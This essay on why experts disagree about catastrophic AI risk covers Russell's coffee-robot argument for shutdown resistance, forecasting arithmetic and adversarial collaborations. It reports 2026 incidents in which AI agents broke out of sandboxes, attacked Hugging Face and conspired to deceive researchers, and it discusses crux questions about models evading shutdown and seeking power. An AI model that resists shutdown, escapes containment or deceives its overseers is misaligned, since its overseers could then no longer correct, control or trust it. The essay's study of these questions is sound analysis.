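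Much of the difference between critics' and enthusiasts' records follows from arithmetic, not insight. Suppose AI has some fault, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody fixes it, so the fix takes ten years on average. A critic who predicts every January that the fault will last another year will typically be right nine times and wrong once, while an enthusiast who predicts a fix every year will be wrong nine times and right once. The critic looks like much the better forecaster, though neither knows when the fix will come and the critic misses the one year that everybody wanted to know about. Brier scores, where lower is better, barely separate the critic from a perfectly informed forecaster. Over the ten years, the critic, who always says 0 per cent, averages 0.10, and the informed forecaster, who says 10 per cent every year, averages 0.09. The enthusiast averages 0.90.

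## Why has the dispute over catastrophic risk produced so few tests?

A yearly prediction that AI will not wipe out humanity will prove correct every year that anyone is alive to check it, so a long run of correct predictions deserves very little credit. People on both sides have had to rely on arguments instead.

### Why a machine might resist

The worried side relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same intermediate things, such as staying switched on. This generalizes Hinton's point about subgoals. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, pressed the idea on LeCun in a 2019 online exchange. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell imagined a robot that wants only to fetch coffee. A person may switch it off on the way, and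 the robot has a button that would switch off the person first. Russell argued that the robot will press the button, and that this requires "no desire for power, no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct", as quoted on the French site Parlons Futur.

Suppose the robot values the coffee at 1 and everything else at 0, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person switches it off. Its expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button. It would do the same if the chance were one in a million.

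If the designer subtracts a penalty c whenever the robot harms someone, pressing the button is worth 1 − c, and the robot leaves it alone as long as c is more than 0.01. A small penalty is therefore enough to fix the button problem. But the robot could also lock the door behind it or lie about where it is going, and the penalty covers these actions only if the designer thought of them or found a general definition of harm that includes them. Much of the risk dispute is about whether designers can anticipate such actions or find such a definition.

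In September 2026, Hinton gave the Atlantic the example of an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. According to Ma, he said that a moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. So Hinton worries less about systems that misunderstand people than about systems that understand them perfectly well and care only about the goal they were given. He added that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done.

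Yudkowsky goes further and doubts that developers can choose the goal at all. They adjust a network's weights until its behaviour scores well, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that the resulting goals would be strange, and that a system far cleverer than people would pursue them using resources people need to stay alive. Bengio also worries about goal-seeking systems but is more hopeful about avoiding them. He has proposed building AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, which would remove the robot's reason for pressing the button.

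### Why a designer might prevent it

LeCun had started the 2019 exchange by posting "Don't Fear the Terminator", an opinion piece he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine won't have it unless somebody builds it in. Russell responded with his robot example, in which the robot harms the person without wanting to dominate anyone.

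LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards, and that designers can add new ones when they see unexpected behaviour. The first point is right about coffee but doesn't apply to a job that never ends, such as running a power grid. The third assumes that people will be able to change the machine's objective. If the machine pursues only its present objective, it has the same reason to stop people from changing that objective as to stop them from switching it off. But LeCun could fairly say that Russell built the problem into the example by giving the robot only one objective.

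LeCun's own design is "objective-driven AI", a system that can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within built-in limits. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying the two essential limits are submission to humans and empathy. He would also add many simpler limits. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives the example of not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

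LeCun wrote this in August 2025 in response to Hinton, who had suggested giving AI something like a mother's instincts towards her child. LeCun called that a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. So the two men agree that advanced AI needs built-in drives that protect people, but they disagree about how hard those drives will be to build. An engineer can write the rule about the knife today, because a robot can measure where its arm is and where the people are, but nobody has written down empathy in a form that a machine can check.

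Companies are also not using LeCun's design. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he gave separate reasons for not fearing today's language models, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that AI taking over the world is science fiction, and that outside mathematics and software today's models only reproduce what people already know. He also said that developers can adjust them not to give dangerous answers, and that progress comes gradually, in one field after another, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jets.

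The comparison with jets is useful because it shows what each side assumes. Engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, each of which killed some people but left others able to learn from it. If AI fails in small ways first, LeCun's confidence is reasonable. Yudkowsky thinks the failure that matters will come when a system is already too capable to stop, so developers would have to get it right the first time.

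Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who argued on LeCun's side in a public debate in 2023, disputes an earlier step in the argument. She doubts that intelligence is separate from goals and can be combined with any of them. In people, goals, common sense and values develop together, so she finds it hard to believe that a machine could outwit humanity without understanding that nobody wanted it to boil the oceans to complete an errand. Hinton has partly conceded this with his "really smart" system. He still worries that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it, as successful fraudsters do. Mitchell would have to reply that understanding and caring will also develop together in machines, and no machines of the relevant kind exist on which to test that.

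### A forecast that nobody can collect on

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the basic reason for the shortage of tests. Forecasters of most other risks can learn from past events, but they can't observe a few AI catastrophes to estimate how often they happen. There is also no standard method for estimating "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe, and people use "doom" to mean anything from extinction to a permanent loss of human power.

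*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0 per cent for LeCun, about 50 for Hinton and Christiano, and almost 100 for Yudkowsky. Hinton's usual figure, however, is 10 to 20 per cent. He explained in a 2024 talk that his own estimate was above 50, but that he lowered it out of respect for others who thought the danger smaller. That is a sensible way to learn from colleagues, but his public figure therefore partly reflects their views, and anyone who treats it as an independent opinion counts those views twice.

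Even a clear number takes a long time to test. Suppose Hinton's 20 per cent covers the next 20 years, and LeCun says zero. If the 20 years pass safely, the scoring rule from the olympiad bet gives LeCun log₂(1 / 0.8), or about 0.3 bits, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust LeCun only 1.25 times as much. Someone who had said 95 per cent would lose about 4.3 bits to LeCun, a factor of 20. A very confident prediction of doom is therefore fairly easy to test if it has a date, but the moderate predictions that probably influence governments more are nearly untestable. If the catastrophe does happen, LeCun would lose an infinite number of bits, but nobody will be there to score the forecasts.

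Warnings are also hard to test because they can change what happens. In September 2026, Amodei warned that without more work on safeguards, swarms of AI agents could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Unusually, this warning has a date, but if no swarm has seized control by September 2027, Amodei can credit the safeguards and LeCun can reply that there was never any danger.

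Christiano and Yudkowsky tried harder than anyone to get around these problems. In his 2022 write-up of the olympiad bet, Christiano said they had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could risk something on them. They couldn't find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". Yudkowsky said he had named several of Christiano's predictions that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, but could also come true on his.

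Christiano offered a bet on economic growth. He gave about a 25 per cent chance that the economy would grow by more than 10 per cent a year for four years running before 2045. But Yudkowsky could win only if the world were so close to ending that there was no time left for four such years, and Christiano admitted that paying out just before the end was unsatisfying. He also thought that evidence seldom refutes a worldview and usually weakens it only slightly, which may be why he was willing to collect evidence worth only fractions of a bit.

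### The rogue agents of 2026

Veiga says an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was given. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases. The best known is the attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. People worried about catastrophic risk had been asked for real examples like these for years, but the cases have not changed LeCun's or Hinton's mind.

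LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint about security that week, but gave it as one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". LeCun and the researcher agree that the sandboxes were bad, but LeCun concludes that companies should build better ones, while the researcher is frightened that they haven't.

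Hinton focuses on what the agents did once they were running. People had told them to find a way to exploit a software flaw. They did, but they also worked out how to cooperate and conspired to deceive the researchers about it. LeCun said the agents had done exactly what they were asked. He meant this as reassurance, but it is close to Hinton's premise. Neither thinks the agents had come to hate anyone.

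A little arithmetic shows why the incidents persuaded so few people. Suppose that at the start of the year Hinton would have given a 90 per cent chance that some company's agents would break out, and that LeCun, who thinks the companies careless, would have given 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they fit what each man says. The break-out then favours Hinton by log₂(0.9 / 0.8), or about 0.17 bits. On these assumptions, a year without any incident would have been much stronger evidence, favouring LeCun by a whole bit, because he would have given it a 20 per cent chance and Hinton only 10 per cent.

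The hacks that followed OpenAI's extra safeguards are more useful. If break-outs come from sloppy engineering, they should become rare once the engineers take care. Some continued, which is mild evidence against LeCun's view, though he can still reply that the new safeguards were as leaky as the old ones. He could rule out that reply by naming in advance a standard he would accept, such as a sandbox that an outside security firm has approved. Hinton could say how many months without a break-out would reassure him.

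The companies could also tell their agents plainly not to hide anything from the researchers, then measure how often the agents do so anyway. An agent that still conceals its actions is not doing exactly what people asked, whatever the state of the sandbox. If an agent stopped concealing its actions when told to, that would support LeCun, though Yudkowsky would suspect that a cleverer agent had merely learnt to hide them better.

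### What the experts had heard of

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out why AI researchers disagree so much about catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. He asked them how well they knew certain ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements.

He concluded that experts divide into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool, and its members tend to think the risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". The other sees future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expects it to develop drives for self-preservation. LeCun would fit comfortably in the first camp and Hinton in the second.

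Many respondents knew little about the ideas that the worried side relies on. Only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. For the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values, the shares were 47 and 33 per cent. Those who knew the safety ideas were more worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

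Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. But people who are worried about AI also have more reason to read about it, and a single survey can't show which came first. The link is also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. When Field had people read a short passage on AI, the average views hardly moved, whether the passage came from Russell, a dramatic forecast or an ordinary news story. If a few pages could cure the ignorance behind scepticism, the change would probably have been bigger. LeCun is a counterexample, since he has been arguing about the coffee robot since 2019.

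The sample is small as well as self-selected. Every average Field gives for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. He recruited most of them through one fellowship programme, which also funded his study.

His figures also suggest that the camps are less separate than their labels imply. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements, though few of the famous opponents represent that position. The two views are compatible, since someone could find claims of near-certain extinction excessive and still want people to work on the problem.

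### Who will sign what

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. By 24 November, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

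Nobody could have predicted the list from the camps.

| Signatory | Earlier position |
|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Wrote with Yudkowsky that superintelligence would kill everyone |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent |
| Max Tegmark | Argued with Bengio, against LeCun and Mitchell, that AI research is an existential threat |
| Gary Marcus | Thinks language models are far from general intelligence; wants regulation |
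| Thomas Dietterich | Defended deep learning against Marcus in 2018 |
| Steven Pinker | Argued in 2018 that fears of runaway AI confuse intelligence with a wish for power |
| Guillaume Verdon | Founded e/acc, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible |

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". They could agree on this because the wording doesn't require them to share a view of the danger. Soares can sign because he thinks Anthropic is building something lethal, and Verdon because he dislikes a company that claims a special right to be in charge. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is impossible could still object to a firm that warns of it and sells it. So the list is good evidence that opinions about risk don't determine opinions about a company, but poor evidence that anyone has changed their estimate of the risk.

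Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Yudkowsky and Mitchell were all missing from the list when it appeared. Their absence is weak evidence, because people fail to sign things for many reasons. Hinton had said only weeks earlier that he was pleased Anthropic gives warnings. LeCun had called Anthropic's chief executive deluded, but he was also unlikely to want to endorse a text that treats escape from human control as a serious possibility.

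In May 2023 the same Center had organised a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Hinton and Bengio also signed, but LeCun, then at Meta, did not, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. The organisers hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously, so they were trying to correct people's beliefs about expert opinion. Three years later Amodei is still warning about the danger, and the Center now criticises him for how his company responds to it.

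Some researchers have changed their positions. In 2019 Bengio invited LeCun to answer Russell's point, and in 2023 he signed the extinction statement. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that in 2025 he and Hinton joined a call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In 2026 Bengio became more optimistic again, after his own research. LeCun's position is much the same as it was in 2019.

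### Who gains

Each side accuses the other of arguing from interest. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and made clear he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much of its effort to AI risk. He called the movement "super toxic" and said its followers in AI companies suffer from "paranoia". He pointed out that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two charities close to the movement, including Open Philanthropy. He said Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy but is "totally into it".

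Forlini reports that Dario Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, though he and other founders have attended the movement's events, and that Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views. An effective altruist can be right about the coffee robot, so the charge, the denial and Daniela Amodei's marriage are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

In November LeCun also accused Amodei of a commercial motive. He wrote on X that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal, and he would stay in control". Open models are those whose weights anyone can download. LeCun compared such a ban to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reported Anthropic's reply that it never sought a ban.

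This seems inconsistent with what LeCun told Forlini the month before, that the warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and bad for the whole industry. Both could be true if Amodei would accept a smaller industry in return for a larger share of it. But LeCun himself dates the warnings to GPT-2, which predates Anthropic, so they can't have begun as its marketing. Many people at the companies also appear to believe the warnings. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could do serious harm.

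Soares, who signed the November statement, makes a better version of the complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), posted under his usual screen name. He takes the leaders of AI companies at their word. They admit a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure this is wrong, but he argues that anyone who takes on such a responsibility, and earns billions by it, has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. This criticism doesn't depend on guessing at Amodei's motives, and Anthropic could answer it by pointing to what it has done to slow the race.

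LeCun is open to the same suspicion, since his company is developing a rival to language models. One way to check for self-interest is to see whether people's views change when their employers do. Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers, which suggests that the job had been holding him back and that the worry was his own. LeCun was calm about extinction when he worked for Facebook and still is now that he runs AMI Labs. The post that provoked LeCun in November showed Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that once a company releases a model's weights, it can neither monitor their use nor take them back. That is true whoever profits from it, and the remaining dispute is about how much harm people could do with such a model.

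## What happens when opponents search for their cruxes together?

Hinton and LeCun have argued about AI risk in public for years without agreeing on an observation that would change either man's mind. Opponents who want to look for one can use adversarial collaboration, a procedure from psychology in which they design a study together and agree beforehand what result would count against whom. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, named the procedure. His interest in it began with a scientific disagreement with his wife.

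### Fifteen extra IQ points

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman recalls that he and fellow psychologist Anne Treisman disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect they were both studying. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it with her. The results came out as he had predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible reason why they fitted her theory after all. When she eventually designed a test of his view, he lost and did the same. He called this sudden cleverness the "15 IQ point benefit".

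His explanation is that people normally reason forwards, from a theory to its consequences. Before the experiment, Treisman could not see how her theory would predict the result, so she provisionally conceded that it didn't. Once she had the result, she had the much easier task of working backwards to a slightly altered theory that predicted it. People can therefore sincerely accept a test, fail it, and then sincerely conclude that the test was bad.

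Kahneman's procedure allows for this:

1. The opponents find a question on which their theories predict different results.
2. They choose an arbiter whom both sides trust, and the arbiter keeps a record of what each side predicted.
3. They design the study together, and each side says in advance which result would count against it.
4. They accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose another experiment once it has thought of new objections.
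5. They publish the results together, along with whatever they still disagree about.

Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig wrote a protocol for collaboration between opponents after a long and sometimes unpleasant collaboration of their own, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In all three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that failed. He came to think this was a good outcome, because researchers unconsciously choose experiments that suit their own theory, while an opponent pushes for ones that might contradict it. But he did not expect the losers to change their minds, saying that "to a good first approximation" people don't do that "about anything that matters".

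A survey of participants is slightly more encouraging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. But nobody said the results had fitted the opponent's theory better than their own, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. If the tests were fair, some participants' theories should have lost, so either those participants didn't respond to the survey or they didn't recognise that their theories had lost.

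### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. Participants worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded arguments that persuaded others.

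The arguments persuaded hardly anyone. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Both groups were also wrong about when an AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The median superforecaster expected it in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but two AIs did so in 2025. That September, the institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to the AI results that came about. The experts had given about 25 per cent. For an olympiad gold by 2025, the superforecasters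 had given 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent, close to Christiano's 8 per cent.

Under the scoring rule from Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky, the experts gain log₂(8.6 / 2.3), or 1.9 bits, on the superforecasters for that question. People who agree about the next three years can still disagree about extinction, so the experts' better olympiad forecast is only weak evidence for their fears, which should not get the same extra weight.

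### Eleven against eleven

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller and much more intensive study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025.

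The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the charity that funded the study, had recommended many of them.

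For eight weeks, sceptics and concerned participants read, forecast and argued on a private forum. Every fortnight, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. They had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

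| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate contributed little to the small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave the public and political reaction to GPT-4 as their reason. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. Another, who had started at one in a hundred million, saw about a 50 per cent chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Anyone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so this sceptic multiplied it by ten.

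Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the gap between the camps, though Field had suggested that it might. At the end, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other camp had written for itself. These sceptics had also read a good deal of the safety literature and questioned safety experts from DeepMind and elsewhere, but they barely changed their views.

### What a crux is worth

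The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. To rank them, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a measure of how much the answer to a question would move somebody. The measure starts from the gap between two probabilities, p and q:

D(p, q) = p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

This is the number of bits by which someone who says p expects to outscore someone who says q. Now suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at r and the chance of the crux event at c. If the event happens, their estimate of the risk will become r₁, and if it doesn't, r₀. The value of information is the average distance they expect to move:

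value of information = c × D(r₁, r) + (1 − c) × D(r₀, r).

If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent and gives the crux event a 20 per cent chance, their estimate might fall to 6.2 per cent if the event happens and rise to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates have to average to today's 25 per cent, and they do (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). The value of information from this crux is 0.042 bits, about 5 per cent of the 0.81 bits the person would gain by finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

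An event that could cut someone's fear by three quarters is a weaker crux than it may sound, because it probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, the person's view hardly changes. Half of the concerned participants had no question much better than this one. The sceptics' best questions were worth a median of 9.5 per cent of what they had left to learn, but they had much less to learn because they were already almost certain.

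Both camps can learn a lot from the answer to a question and still be equally far apart, so the study also measured how much resolving a crux would reduce the disagreement between two people. Their disagreement is D(p, q) + D(q, p), which combines what each would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. The value of discrimination is their current disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known. To calculate that expectation, the organisers used the geometric mean of the two people's odds on the event as a compromise between their forecasts.

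The best question for reconciling the camps was whether METR, or a similar evaluation group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Here is how it worked for a typical pair, under the names that the study gave them:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds this | 15% | 31.5% | |
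| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise estimate is a 22 per cent chance that METR finds these abilities. On that estimate, Blake and Yael can expect to end up about 21.7 points apart, one point closer than they are now. Their disagreement shrinks by 5.35 per cent on the logarithmic measure. They will disagree more if METR finds the abilities, and move closer only if it doesn't, because Yael then becomes less worried.

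The answers to some questions would push people further apart. Concerned participants would become much less worried if at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic would not move. "They seem to think very differently to me", one sceptic explained. Each camp's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That is sensible if trusted colleagues would do so only for good reasons, but it leaves each side waiting for its own experts to change their minds.

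The study was most useful for showing which popular arguments would not help resolve the disagreement. Six questions had no value to the median person in either camp, including whether the American economy would grow by 4 per cent a year, whether AI would write successful apps and journal articles, and whether the government would require safety tests. The concerned median gave a 43 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year by 2070, and the sceptical median gave 2 per cent. But the participants could not agree on what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign that people had learnt to control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI had arrived. MacAskill and Moll's careful bet on American growth will therefore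 settle little about the danger, though it will show who was right about the economy.

The forecasts behind these measures are fragile. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions, and when the organisers gave them an hour on one about two escalating AI disasters, the answer reversed. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that such disasters would raise the risk to 37 per cent. After an hour, the median was 17 per cent, which meant the disasters would lower the risk, possibly because they would frighten people into acting. With only 11 people in each camp, many of the rankings could also depend on who happened to take part.

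### What has happened since

Most of the questions run until 2030, but at least one has probably been answered. That question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers), an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. AI would count as responsible if a panel judged that prompts to it had identified "the key pieces of a solution". The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. Alpöge contributed his own ideas to the proof, but Claude's part should be enough under that wording.

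The sceptics had given this event a 20 per cent chance and the concerned participants only 10, so the sceptics, though less worried about AI, score one bit better for having thought it more likely. The result astonished mathematicians, but it is a very poor crux and should hardly affect the two camps' disagreement. When asked in 2023 what they would think after such a result, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the median sceptic at 0.12 per cent, the same figures the two camps finished with.

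Another question, closer to the argument between LeCun and Hinton, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which includes hacking on its own initiative. The median forecast was 30 per cent in the concerned group and 5 per cent among the sceptics. The attack on Hugging Face might count, but LeCun would say that OpenAI's agents were following instructions, and the judges would have to decide whether stopping a group of agents amounts to disabling the system. If they decided that the attack counted, the median sceptic would move from about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

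The METR question still has four years to run. The 2026 break-outs alone don't settle it, because an evaluator has to find all three abilities.

### Closer over a thousand years

Near-term events explained little of the disagreement, so the organisers also asked about the long run. They defined a group of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in human wellbeing, all caused by AI. These are the median answers:

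| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period the camps are only ten points apart. (The sceptics' column sums to more than 100 because each figure is a separate median.) Both camps also thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned camp and 2450 for the sceptics. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and a good chance that society would choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

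This makes the sceptics sound much less relaxed than 0.12 per cent suggests, and several said that even a 1 per cent risk was alarming. Part of the original gap therefore came from the strict definition of catastrophe. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, who broadly shared the concerned camp's forecasts, similarly found the focus on extinction misleading because they thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. But a wide gap remained when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years. The median was still 32 per cent for the concerned camp and 1 per cent for the sceptics. Nobody has a record of forecasting over a thousand years, so the agreement about the year 3023 may only mean that both camps were guessing.

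Rosenberg and colleagues think the rest of the disagreement comes from general habits of thought. Sceptics start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and elaborate theories usually turn out wrong. Concerned participants start from the fact that humans, a cleverer species, wiped out many others. Both sides also argue that an outcome is less likely if many things must all happen to produce it. Yael listed "Extinction looks conjunctive" among the sceptics' best points and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" among her own side's. A sceptic might list six things that must all go wrong and give each an even chance, which makes catastrophe 1.6 per cent likely. A worried person might list three things that must all go right and give each a 70 per cent chance, which makes survival 34 per cent likely. The two disagree about which outcome will happen unless somebody prevents it, and no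 event by 2030 is likely to settle that.

### Agreement without an experiment

In 2025, some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* tried something less formal, a joint article for the magazine Asterisk with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The two teams have opposed views of AI's future. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

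They agreed on more than their readers might have expected. They wrote that AI will be at least as important as the internet, but that it may keep failing at mundane tasks and that strong AGI may not arrive this decade. If strong AGI did arrive soon, they agreed, it would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to rapidly improve AI.

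Much of this agreement is conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that strong AGI would be extraordinary because they don't expect it soon, and the *AI 2027* team can accept that today's AI is normal because their story is about what comes next. The article left open how soon strong AGI will come and how fast it will change the world, which is most of what the teams had been arguing about. But it identifies several points policymakers can act on without waiting for those answers, which is more than the 22 forecasters produced in eight weeks. The forecasters did learn how little their disagreement would shrink if particular events happened, which a list of shared opinions can't show.

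### A harder test, on consciousness

Neither of those exercises included an experiment that one side could fail. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscientists, ran one on two theories of consciousness and published the results in Nature in 2025. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a whole. Its supporters predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised as long as a person was seeing a picture. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Its supporters predicted a burst of activity there both when the picture appeared and when it vanished.

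The consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people by three methods. It didn't find the lasting synchrony that one theory predicted at the back of the brain, and the final burst that the other predicted at the front was mostly missing. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct. As in Kahneman's own collaborations, both sides had been wrong about something, and the leading supporters of each kept their theory.

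The collaboration didn't calm the field either. In September 2023, after the consortium presented its first results, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory, and argued that the experiments tested some supporters' predictions rather than the theory's central claims.

The procedure may encourage that last problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another consciousness collaboration called INTREPID, points out that every theory must make a prediction about a joint experiment. Opponents may therefore settle on an experiment that matters little to any of them. A fair test for LeCun and Marcus would face the same difficulty, since a task on which both were willing to make a prediction might miss what either cares about most.

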